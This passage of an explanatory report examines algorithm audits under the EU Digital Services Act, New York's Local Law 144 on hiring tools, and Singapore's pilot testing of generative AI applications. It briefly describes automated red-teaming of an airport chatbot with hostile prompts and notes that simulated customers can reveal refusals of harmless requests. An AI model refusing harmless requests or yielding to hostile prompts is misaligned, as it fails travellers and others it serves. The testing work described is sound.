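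The Act does not provide a settled benchmark for these duties. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), John Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure. They looked at whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a response. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticised auditors' reluctance to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those from recommender systems.

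For example, a platform must do an extra risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended clearer internal rules on when to do this. According to Albert, none of them named a feature that should have been assessed, a step that would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

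The 2025 results were similarly skewed toward what auditors can easily check. KPMG found that 87% of services received a positive conclusion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments. Only 32% received one on identifying and assessing the risks, and 30% on reducing them.

### Results from three rounds

KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the Act, compared the reports from late 2024 with those from late 2025. Its percentages for the overall opinions work out as the following numbers of services:

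| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

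Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first year, perhaps because it includes the two without an overall opinion. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, were due for their first audits in 2025 but had not published a report by December.

The share of negative conclusions almost halved, but some results got worse. Negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of them in 2025. Snapchat and the adult site Stripchat had none that year. Because four of the services in the 2025 figures were new, the totals do not show how much any one platform improved.

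The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) described the available reports on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, but some were still missing, so it was too early for a full comparison. They found that most companies now measured their child protection against the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, and that generative AI had gone from an emerging threat to a routine part of the risk assessments.

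The guidelines gave auditors something more specific to check. KPMG notes that the guidelines do not accept a user's own statement of age as sufficient and call for age verification where content is high-risk. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, had found it non-compliant on protecting minors the year before, but Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant a second time.

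The system will soon also cover a chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December 2026 as the deadline for meeting the extra duties.

### When auditors withhold an opinion

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. All three belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition. It advised auditors that they should often give no conclusion on an obligation the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert thinks that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

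FTI, which audited X that year, did not follow this advice and issued the only negative conclusions on systemic risk in that round of audits. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, content moderation and advertising affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not give it to FTI.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the next audit. BDO withheld its conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating.

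Albert treats X's change of auditor as a warning that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. Companies can have better reasons to change auditors, and some other EU rules require them to do so periodically to protect independence. X's negative conclusions disappeared in the 2025 round, when KPMG reached only positive conclusions, some with comments. KPMG's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of ongoing investigations. Some of the fall in negative conclusions between the two rounds therefore came from a change of auditor, and not all of it reflects better compliance.

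Waiting for the Commission can also leave the public without an audit opinion for years. The Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion in 2025 because so many investigations were open. In December 2026, the Commission announced a provisional finding that Meta had failed to adequately assess or reduce the risk of scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission believes this risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding.

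### How far the comparison with finance holds

The routines of financial auditing carry over fairly well to algorithms. Auditors can use established standards for collecting and checking evidence and for controlling the quality of their own work. These routines suit any claim an auditor can confirm from records or by repeating a calculation, such as a selection rate or a list of people with access to a model.

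Financial assurance methods work less well where nobody has agreed on how to measure the harm. If a company reports sales of €10 million when it made €9 million, the auditor can compare the €1 million error with the company's profits to decide whether it is material. Auditors have no common unit for adding a teenager's lost sleep to a voter's false belief, and no agreed point at which the total becomes material. They can still give reasonable assurance that a platform wrote and approved a risk assessment, but can hardly give the same assurance that the platform has reduced harm enough.

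Albert concludes that platforms are largely left to define the standards by which auditors judge them. This would matter less if the platforms' own assessments were rigorous, but *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by the European non-profit ECNL, found major gaps in them and concluded that they were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. Hiring tools are easier to audit because the impact ratio gives auditors a number to check, although it measures only one kind of harm.

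Another difference is that a company's sales for last year are fixed once the year ends, while a platform can change its recommender at any time. BDO's second-round report, which X (2025) published in late November, covers a period that ended on 30 June, so the version of the service it described was about five months old by then.

Financial auditors also work within institutions that algorithm auditors mostly lack. Lam and colleagues point to independence rules that have two centuries of practice behind them and regulators who enforce them. Financial auditors can issue four defined types of opinion, including a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why. The Digital Services Act supplies some of this structure by fixing the possible opinions and requiring publication. But the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel has questioned whether auditors have a sound legal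 basis for withholding conclusions during investigations. Albert reported in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

Even with strong institutions, audits still depend on trust. Lam and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes a "regress of mistrust" in which an audit shifts trust from the company to the auditor, who must then be checked too. Published methods would make that check easier, but in the 2025 reports KPMG found that auditors were inconsistent about disclosing how they had tested each obligation.

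Regulators can supply some of the missing criteria, as the Commission did for child protection. But Lam and colleagues warn that if a law is too restrictive, auditors may work through a checklist that misses the law's purpose. Their example is Local Law 144, which specifies in detail how companies must disclose their impact ratios but does not require them to act on any bias the ratios reveal.

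## What did New York's compulsory audits of hiring tools show?

Pymetrics and HireVue chose to have their hiring software audited, but New York City now requires such audits. Since 5 July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in the city from using certain software to decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and employers published enough audits for researchers to compare.

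### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to give each candidate a simple result, such as a score or rank. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

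Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. If one invites the top 90 applicants on the tool's ranked list to interview, and the other treats rank as one of five equally important considerations, only the first needs an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of the tool requires an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgement.

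Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, trace this wording to lobbying. They read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rules, some of which came from organisations that included members of the research team. Software vendors asked for narrower definitions. Civil society groups asked the city to delete "substantially assist" because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept the phrase.

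### What auditors must calculate

For tools that select candidates or sort them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The rule from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) uses the sex and race or ethnicity categories that employers already report to the federal government. Auditors must also calculate these figures for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, an audit can contain up to 23 ratios.

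For tools that only give scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. If 55% of men and 45% of women scored above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

Auditors normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, but may use test data if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. They may also pool records from several employers. According to the law firm Seyfarth, an employer can rely on other employers' records only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool.

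The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still justify the exclusion and give that group's number of applicants and selection or scoring rate.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it, although anti-discrimination laws still apply. Penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day are for failing to audit, publish the results or notify candidates.

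### Why the median can hide a gap

An early draft of the city's rules required auditors to compare the average scores of different groups. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither this method nor the median method that replaced it can reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells the audits the law requires.

Counting the people who score above the median amounts to assuming that half the candidates succeed. Like pymetrics's standard test, this method can miss a gap that appears only at a higher cut-off.

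In one of the paper's invented examples, two groups both average 50 points, but the second group's scores are more spread out (a standard deviation of 14, against 6 for the first). Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer sets its cut-off at 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second pass, a ratio of 0.2. At a cut-off of 40, the first group has the advantage, with 95% passing against 76%.

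Filippi and colleagues also examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 points out of 100. They compared groups by sex and by ethnicity for each model, making 20 comparisons. In four of these, at least one group's result under the four-fifths rule changed depending on whether the median or the company's cut-off was used. In three of the four, a group passed at the median but failed at the company's cut-off. For one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the company's cut-off. In the fourth, a group failed only at the median.

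The median therefore usually agreed with the real cut-off in this company's data, and one of the three disagreements was only a difference between 0.80 and 0.79. But the company's cut-off was close to the middle of the scale, and the median would probably do worse for an employer that accepts only the highest scorers.

Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which a group's ratio is at least 0.8. They agree that an auditor who knows the real cut-off should use it.

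### Few employers published an audit

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, for audit reports and the notices that tell candidates about the software. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

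Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates or offered popular internships, so the study provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, so the share with a report, about 5%, may be higher than it is among similar employers in general.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a visible report may not use such software, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have chosen not to publish its audit, sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents where outsiders cannot find them. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance because they do not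 know how many employers the law covers.

The researchers also contacted employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

The published results looked good. After the researchers removed duplicates, 13 reports remained, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But some auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Another employer took down a report with low ratios before the Cornell search began, for unknown reasons.

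Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. A year-long violation costs at most $547,500 if the city counts one violation a day, while an unfavourable audit could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs far more. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unpublished ones, although Wright and colleagues could not prove it.

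Candidates who do find an audit may not be able to do much with it. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer generally doesn't have to offer one. The employer also doesn't have to disclose how biased its human recruiters are, so a candidate cannot tell whether avoiding the software would help.

### What auditors said about the work

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. Most of the auditors they interviewed approved of the law's aims but did not think it worked well. The sample was small, and some known auditors declined to take part.

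The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried out the audit, some advised on how to reduce bias, some certified that another firm had done the audit properly, and several combined these roles. In finance, US law prohibits auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. One Local Law 144 auditor defended working closely with clients, arguing that better data made for a better audit. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

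Auditors often had difficulty getting data. The law places its duties on the employer, but the software's vendor usually controls the records. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor, and others found that confidentiality agreements blocked access. The problem arises partly because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not a software company based elsewhere.

Auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. One said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave excellent results. The city's rules do not allow auditors to guess people's sex or race, but interviewees said some guessed from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men because about half the US population is.

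Some interviewees did see benefits. One said clients went through "the stages of grief" over their results before accepting them, and that the law had made companies start discussing responsible AI. Another said the paperwork helped ordinary staff feel entitled to a say in how their company used AI. Groves and colleagues did not measure whether these discussions changed any hiring decisions.

### What 116 audits contained

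In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team, led from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, spent hundreds of hours searching because the city kept no public list. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each tool and job separately. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

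Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they studied. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios out of 386, but they were counting individual ratios rather than audits. If an audit contains 23 ratios and each has an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, the audit has about a 50% chance of containing at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also studied more reports over a longer period.

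All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. The researchers treated the results for sex, race and the two combined as separate sets, and 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The reliability of these figures depends on the data behind them. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. One auditor produced the test scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so the audit would tend to find little bias regardless of how the real tool behaved. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

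Pooling data from several employers caused a different problem. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to repeat results from the same analysis by DCI Consulting Group. Pooling is legal, but someone applying to JetBlue could not tell how many of the people in its report had applied there. If JetBlue used a different cut-off from the others, the report might not describe its hiring at all.

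Auditors also interpreted the impact ratio in different ways. The group with the highest rate has a ratio of exactly 1, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Most of these were audits of HireVue tools by DCI, which sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate.

Basic facts were often missing from the audits. In 86% of them, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it, and in 62% they could not identify the job. Of the 25 reports from 2023, they could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, but the public record does not show which. Several employers or auditors had also posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.

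Some companies made strong claims based on this evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not show how many applicants were in each group. BABL AI, whose criterion audit checks software against detailed requirements, declared that Eightfold's matching software had passed, although demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit with a failing result, but clients may have kept failures private.

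### When sex or race is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of at least some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city's rules require auditors to count them but leave them out of the ratios, which can change the result considerably.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 800 state their sex. Those 800 are 400 men, of whom 200 advance, and 400 women, of whom 170 advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.425 for women, so the published impact ratio for women is 0.85.

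Now suppose that the other 200 applicants are 100 men, of whom 60 advance, and 100 women, of whom 20 advance. The full results are:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known applicants who advance | 200 of 400 | 170 of 400 | 0.85 |
| Unknown applicants who advance | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.33 |
| All applicants who advance | 260 of 500 (0.52) | 190 of 500 (0.38) | 0.73 |

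The true ratio is below four-fifths (0.8), but an audit that correctly followed the city's rules would report 0.85. A reader could see that the calculation left out 200 people, but not how leaving them out changed the ratio.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much applicants whose group was unknown could change the results. For each group, they assumed that all these applicants belonged to it, then calculated its selection rate if none of them had advanced and if all of them had. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom advanced, and *x* applicants are unknown, its rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). They divided both figures by the most-selected group's rate, which they left unchanged.

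For the women in the example, the lower rate is 170/600, or 0.28, and the higher rate is 370/600, or 0.62. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives ratios from about 0.57 to 1.23. The published ratio of 0.85 is therefore compatible with either a large disadvantage or a clear advantage for women.

By this method, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. The method assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages show what share of the published results could be overturned by missing data, not what share of the tools were biased.

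An auditor could narrow the range with information the employer already has. In the example, the employer knows that 80 of the 200 unknown applicants advanced and 120 did not. If the men's rate is still held at 0.5, the ratio is lowest, at 0.65, when the 120 who failed were all women and the 80 who advanced were all men. It is highest, at 1.04, when the 80 were all women and the 120 were all men. This range is still wide, but it is much more useful than 0.85 alone.

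### How to write a better audit law

Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future laws:

| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Audits are hard to find | Employers submit audits to the regulator, which publishes them in one place |
| New audits replace old ones | Employers keep earlier audits online |
| Reports differ in format and leave out details | Employers use a standard format that software can read, giving the tool's version and dates |
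| Audits cover only sex and race | Auditors also consider characteristics such as disability, pregnancy and age |
| Auditors may see too little of the system | The law gives auditors more access |
| Many people's sex or race is unknown | Auditors report these people's results and a range of uncertainty |
| Pooled data and medians hide real practice | Auditors explain their data and measure gaps at every cut-off |
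| Auditors and vendors draw their own conclusions | Auditors give a verdict under published guidelines |
| Readers do not know who acts on the results | Reports explain who reviewed the audit and how the employer makes decisions about bias |
| Employers face few consequences | Employers register an audit before using a tool, and the regulator enforces the law |

They admit that many of these changes would be difficult and that even all ten would probably not be enough.

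The auditing firm Eticas reached some similar conclusions while building software to automate these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out that the law lets auditors use data from any place and period, and that the populations in some published audits did not look like New York's. They want future audits to use only data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city.

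They also want to end the exclusion for groups below 2%, which often removes Indigenous people from the ratios. In New York's population, men of two or more races and women of two or more races also each fall below 2%. But restricting the data to one city and one year would make small groups smaller and their ratios even less reliable. Since the summary must already give the excluded groups' numbers and rates, regulators could combine these over several years.

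Two of the firm's other points would apply to almost any audit law. An impact ratio for one tool covers only one step in hiring, and managers may add or remove bias later. Auditors also depend on data from the company they are auditing. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems, running the software alongside the developer and the auditor. A company that submitted misleading data would then risk getting caught.

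### How well the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the audit law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, DLA Piper reports. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, sells audits under the law and may benefit from stricter enforcement.

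The city has not confirmed the 17 potential violations, but the difference suggests that the department's checks were not very thorough. The department had not used its own formal workbook for investigations or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

All 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers that had published audits, so the check could find faults in those audits but not employers that had illegally published none. To find those employers, the department relied mainly on complaints from the public. When state auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

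The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations and most of the test complaints had been misrouted. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more expert help and closer checks of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found.

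Wright and colleagues wrote that the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could enforce the law much more actively without amending it.

The New York City Council's Local Law 25, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how automated employment tools and other algorithms affect employees.

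### Bad drafting or a limit of compulsory audits?

Many of these problems seem to result from poor drafting. The city could have defined the covered tools by what the software does, regardless of how much weight each employer claims to give it. It could also have collected the reports in one place and required auditors to use real cut-offs. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission names the platforms that need audits, so outsiders can tell when an audit is missing. New York has too many employers for officials to name each one, but a compulsory register of tools could similarly help outsiders spot missing audits.

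Even under a better-drafted law, employers would still choose and pay their auditors and have a reason to hide bad results. A pass mark would give the results consequences, but it would also reward employers for choosing favourable data and vendors for tuning their models to produce the required number. Wright and colleagues discuss protecting employers from lawsuits if they publish their audit results. This might bring more bad results to light, but it could also weaken applicants' ability to use those results in court.

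In 2026 the federal government retreated from the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. That change may make it less risky for employers to publish their audit results, although applicants can still sue. It may also reduce the pressure on employers to fix a tool with a low ratio.

Local Law 144's poor drafting seems to better explain why so few audits appeared and why they are so hard to interpret. The conflicts of interest that come with any compulsory audit probably explain more of why bad results stayed private. Researchers cannot properly separate the two effects because no similar city has tried a better-written law. They also cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody has comparable hiring results from before and after it took effect.

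Illinois has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions under its human rights law since 1 January 2026, and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The discrimination is illegal whether or not anyone has published an audit, but an employer would still need to test its software to know whether it was complying.

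## What did pilot tests of live generative AI applications reveal?

New York's auditors can calculate an impact ratio because hiring tools give each candidate a score or a rank. Generative AI applications mostly produce text, and a medical summary or a chatbot's reply can be wrong in ways that no single ratio can measure. From February to May 2025, Singapore ran a trial to find out how specialists test such applications.

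The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit, and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It brought together 17 organisations that had built or adopted a generative AI application and 16 firms that test such applications. Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were open to limited groups of users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served organisations' own staff and five served outside users. A person was part of the workflow in 12 of the 17.

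### Why the testers examined whole applications

Most work on AI testing concerns foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build into many different products. The organisers tested finished applications instead, for two reasons. First, the consequences of an error depend on where the application is used. An error that staff would tolerate from an office helpdesk could harm a patient in a hospital. Second, an application connects a model to databases, search tools and older software, and any of these can fail.

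Thirteen of the 17 applications used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model, which writes an answer. If the search finds last year's refund policy, even a perfect model will give the customer the wrong answer, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

The rules required the tester to come from outside the organisation that had built or deployed the application. They limited the pilot to technical testing and excluded checks on whether a company had followed proper procedures. The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, had judged mostly controls and documents.

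### Four choices in every test

Each tester had to choose which risks to test, how to measure them, what to feed into the application, and who or what would grade the output.

Inaccurate or incomplete answers were the most common worry, but some risks were specific to one application. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, wanted to avoid answers that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), the testing firm AIDX struggled to find the local knowledge it needed, so Fourtitude supplied example prompts for AIDX to build on. Even then, it was unclear whether some answers were acceptable, because that depended on a country's norms and legal precedents. AIDX also found it hard to interpret the share of attacks that succeeded, since a rate of 3%, for instance,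 can't be judged good or bad without results from a comparable chatbot.

AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes a test of a Standard Chartered application that uses client data and the bank's market outlooks to draft emails for relationship managers to send to clients. The test measured accuracy by how often a draft invented something or contradicted its sources, and robustness by the cosine similarity of drafts produced from the same inputs. To calculate this similarity, software turns each draft into a list of numbers and compares two lists, *a* and *b*, using the formula *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|). A result close to 1 means the drafts are very similar. But ten drafts that repeat the same wrong interest rate would also score close to 1, so a high robustness score means little unless the drafts are also accurate.

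The organisers warn that even a standard metric can have two meanings. "Faithfulness" can measure whether the sources support a statement or only whether they do not contradict it. Suppose the bank's outlook predicts that interest rates will fall, and a draft tells the client they will fall in March. The outlook does not mention March, so the draft fails under the first meaning and passes under the second.

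AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, is the clearest example of how testers created test data. Two firms tested it, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025). PRISM Eval used automated red-teaming to create thousands of hostile prompts, and a language model scored the replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information. Guardrails AI worked with the airport to invent types of customer, then generated realistic questions based on them.

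The simulated customers could reveal whether the chatbot refused harmless requests, a fault that hostile prompts would miss. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score from PRISM Eval but be useless to travellers. Public benchmarks would not have helped much, since they do not cover an individual airport's shops and services. Testers in the pilot used these benchmarks mainly for general risks such as toxic content.

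The last choice is the evaluator, which grades the output. In AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), the tester of a bank's chatbot combined a language model, human experts and statistical comparisons of text. Each has a weakness. Leigh Bates of PwC points out in the pilot's main report that statistical methods can miss nuances of language, and that human experts are more reliable but cannot review enough answers to produce statistically meaningful results.

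### Language models as judges

When a language model acts as a judge, the tester gives it the user's question, the application's answer and grading instructions, sometimes with a correct answer for comparison. The AI Verify Foundation's account of the pilot gives inconsistent counts of how many testers used this method. In the text, 14 used language models as judges and 13 used human reviewers, but the table has these numbers the other way around. Either way, at least ten of the 17 cases must have involved both.

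A judge's mistakes can easily outnumber the application's. Suppose an application gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are bad. The judge catches 18 of the bad answers but also fails 49 of the 980 good ones, or 5%. It reports 67 failures, a rate of 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%.

Testers therefore compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the discrepancy rate as the share of tasks on which the judge and the human give different pass-or-fail verdicts, leaving out tasks the human could not assess. In the example, the judge's verdict differs from the experts' on 51 answers, or 5.1%. A judge that passed every answer would differ on only 20, or 2%, but would catch none of the bad answers. When failures are rare, a tester should instead report separately how many bad answers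 the judge caught and how many good answers it failed.

The human check must also be independent of the judge. In the exercise Seah and colleagues describe, annotators could consult the models' verdicts while forming their own, which may have made the two agree more often. Bates says bias could also arise if the judge and the application use the same or related models, though PwC had not observed this in its own assessments.

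In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, advises testers to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead testers to focus on whatever is easy to score by machine.

### Two extra checks at Changi General Hospital

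Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, found a way to rely less on a model to judge its application's output. The application reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, summarises the key facts, and recommends a follow-up schedule based on US medical guidelines. The hospital wanted to use it at scale without staff having to check every summary.

Before the pilot, the hospital had graded the summaries with a popular open-source tool that gave each one a single quality score. Such a score can weight every fact equally. A summary with seven of eight facts right might score 88% even if the wrong one is the number of polyps, an error that could change the patient's care.

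AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes what SoftServe, a consulting company, did instead. The hospital changed its instructions to the model so that the application listed eight key facts in a fixed format. Medical experts provided the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised reports. SoftServe then added two checks inside the pipeline:

- A Python script compared each fact that the application had extracted with the experts' version.
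- SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as rules in Python, applied them to the extracted facts, and compared the resulting recommendation with the experts' recommendation.

An ordinary program can do both checks because it only has to compare numbers and categories. It doesn't have to judge whether a paragraph is a good summary, a kind of task testers usually give to a language model. The checks also help locate faults. If the facts are wrong, the hospital needs to improve extraction. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault lies in how the application applies the guidelines.

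Sometimes the application reached the right recommendation from wrong facts, which can happen when several criteria lead to the same advice. For example, a simplified rule might recall a patient in three years if there are at least five polyps or if any polyp measures 10 mm or more. If a patient has six polyps and the application reads the largest as 8 mm instead of 12 mm, the advice is still three years, so a test of the final output would miss the error. The same misreading in a patient with two polyps would delay the next examination.

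The new checks also had faults. SoftServe's code did not cover some unusual cases, and the team did not run a planned test of whether the experts' answers were consistent with the guidelines. The evaluation still used a language model to help extract facts. The exercise took the two organisations about 30 hours, and the accuracy figures remain confidential. SoftServe and the hospital thought that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports, and that getting experts to label more would remain a problem.

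### What took the time

Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Few had usable historical records, and data from live use was not an option during the pilot. Hospital records needed new labels from experts, and privacy or security concerns prevented other organisations from sharing records freely.

In five cases, testers had trouble with the software connection to the application, such as slow responses or query limits. In four cases, they could not see enough of what happened between the user's question and the final answer. In three, they reported that the same question produced different answers on different runs, which made results hard to repeat.

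Many pilots took 50 to 100 hours of work spread over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Testers spent much of the schedule deciding what to test and how, so most ran only a few hundred cases. PRISM Eval and Verify AI, which tested a road safety chatbot, ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

### How much can a few hundred tests prove?

If an application fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after *n* tests with no failures is about 3/*n*.

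| Independent tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for a chatbot that helps staff find a form, but at a hospital that uses generative AI to summarize 10,000 reports a year, it would mean 100 wrong summaries.

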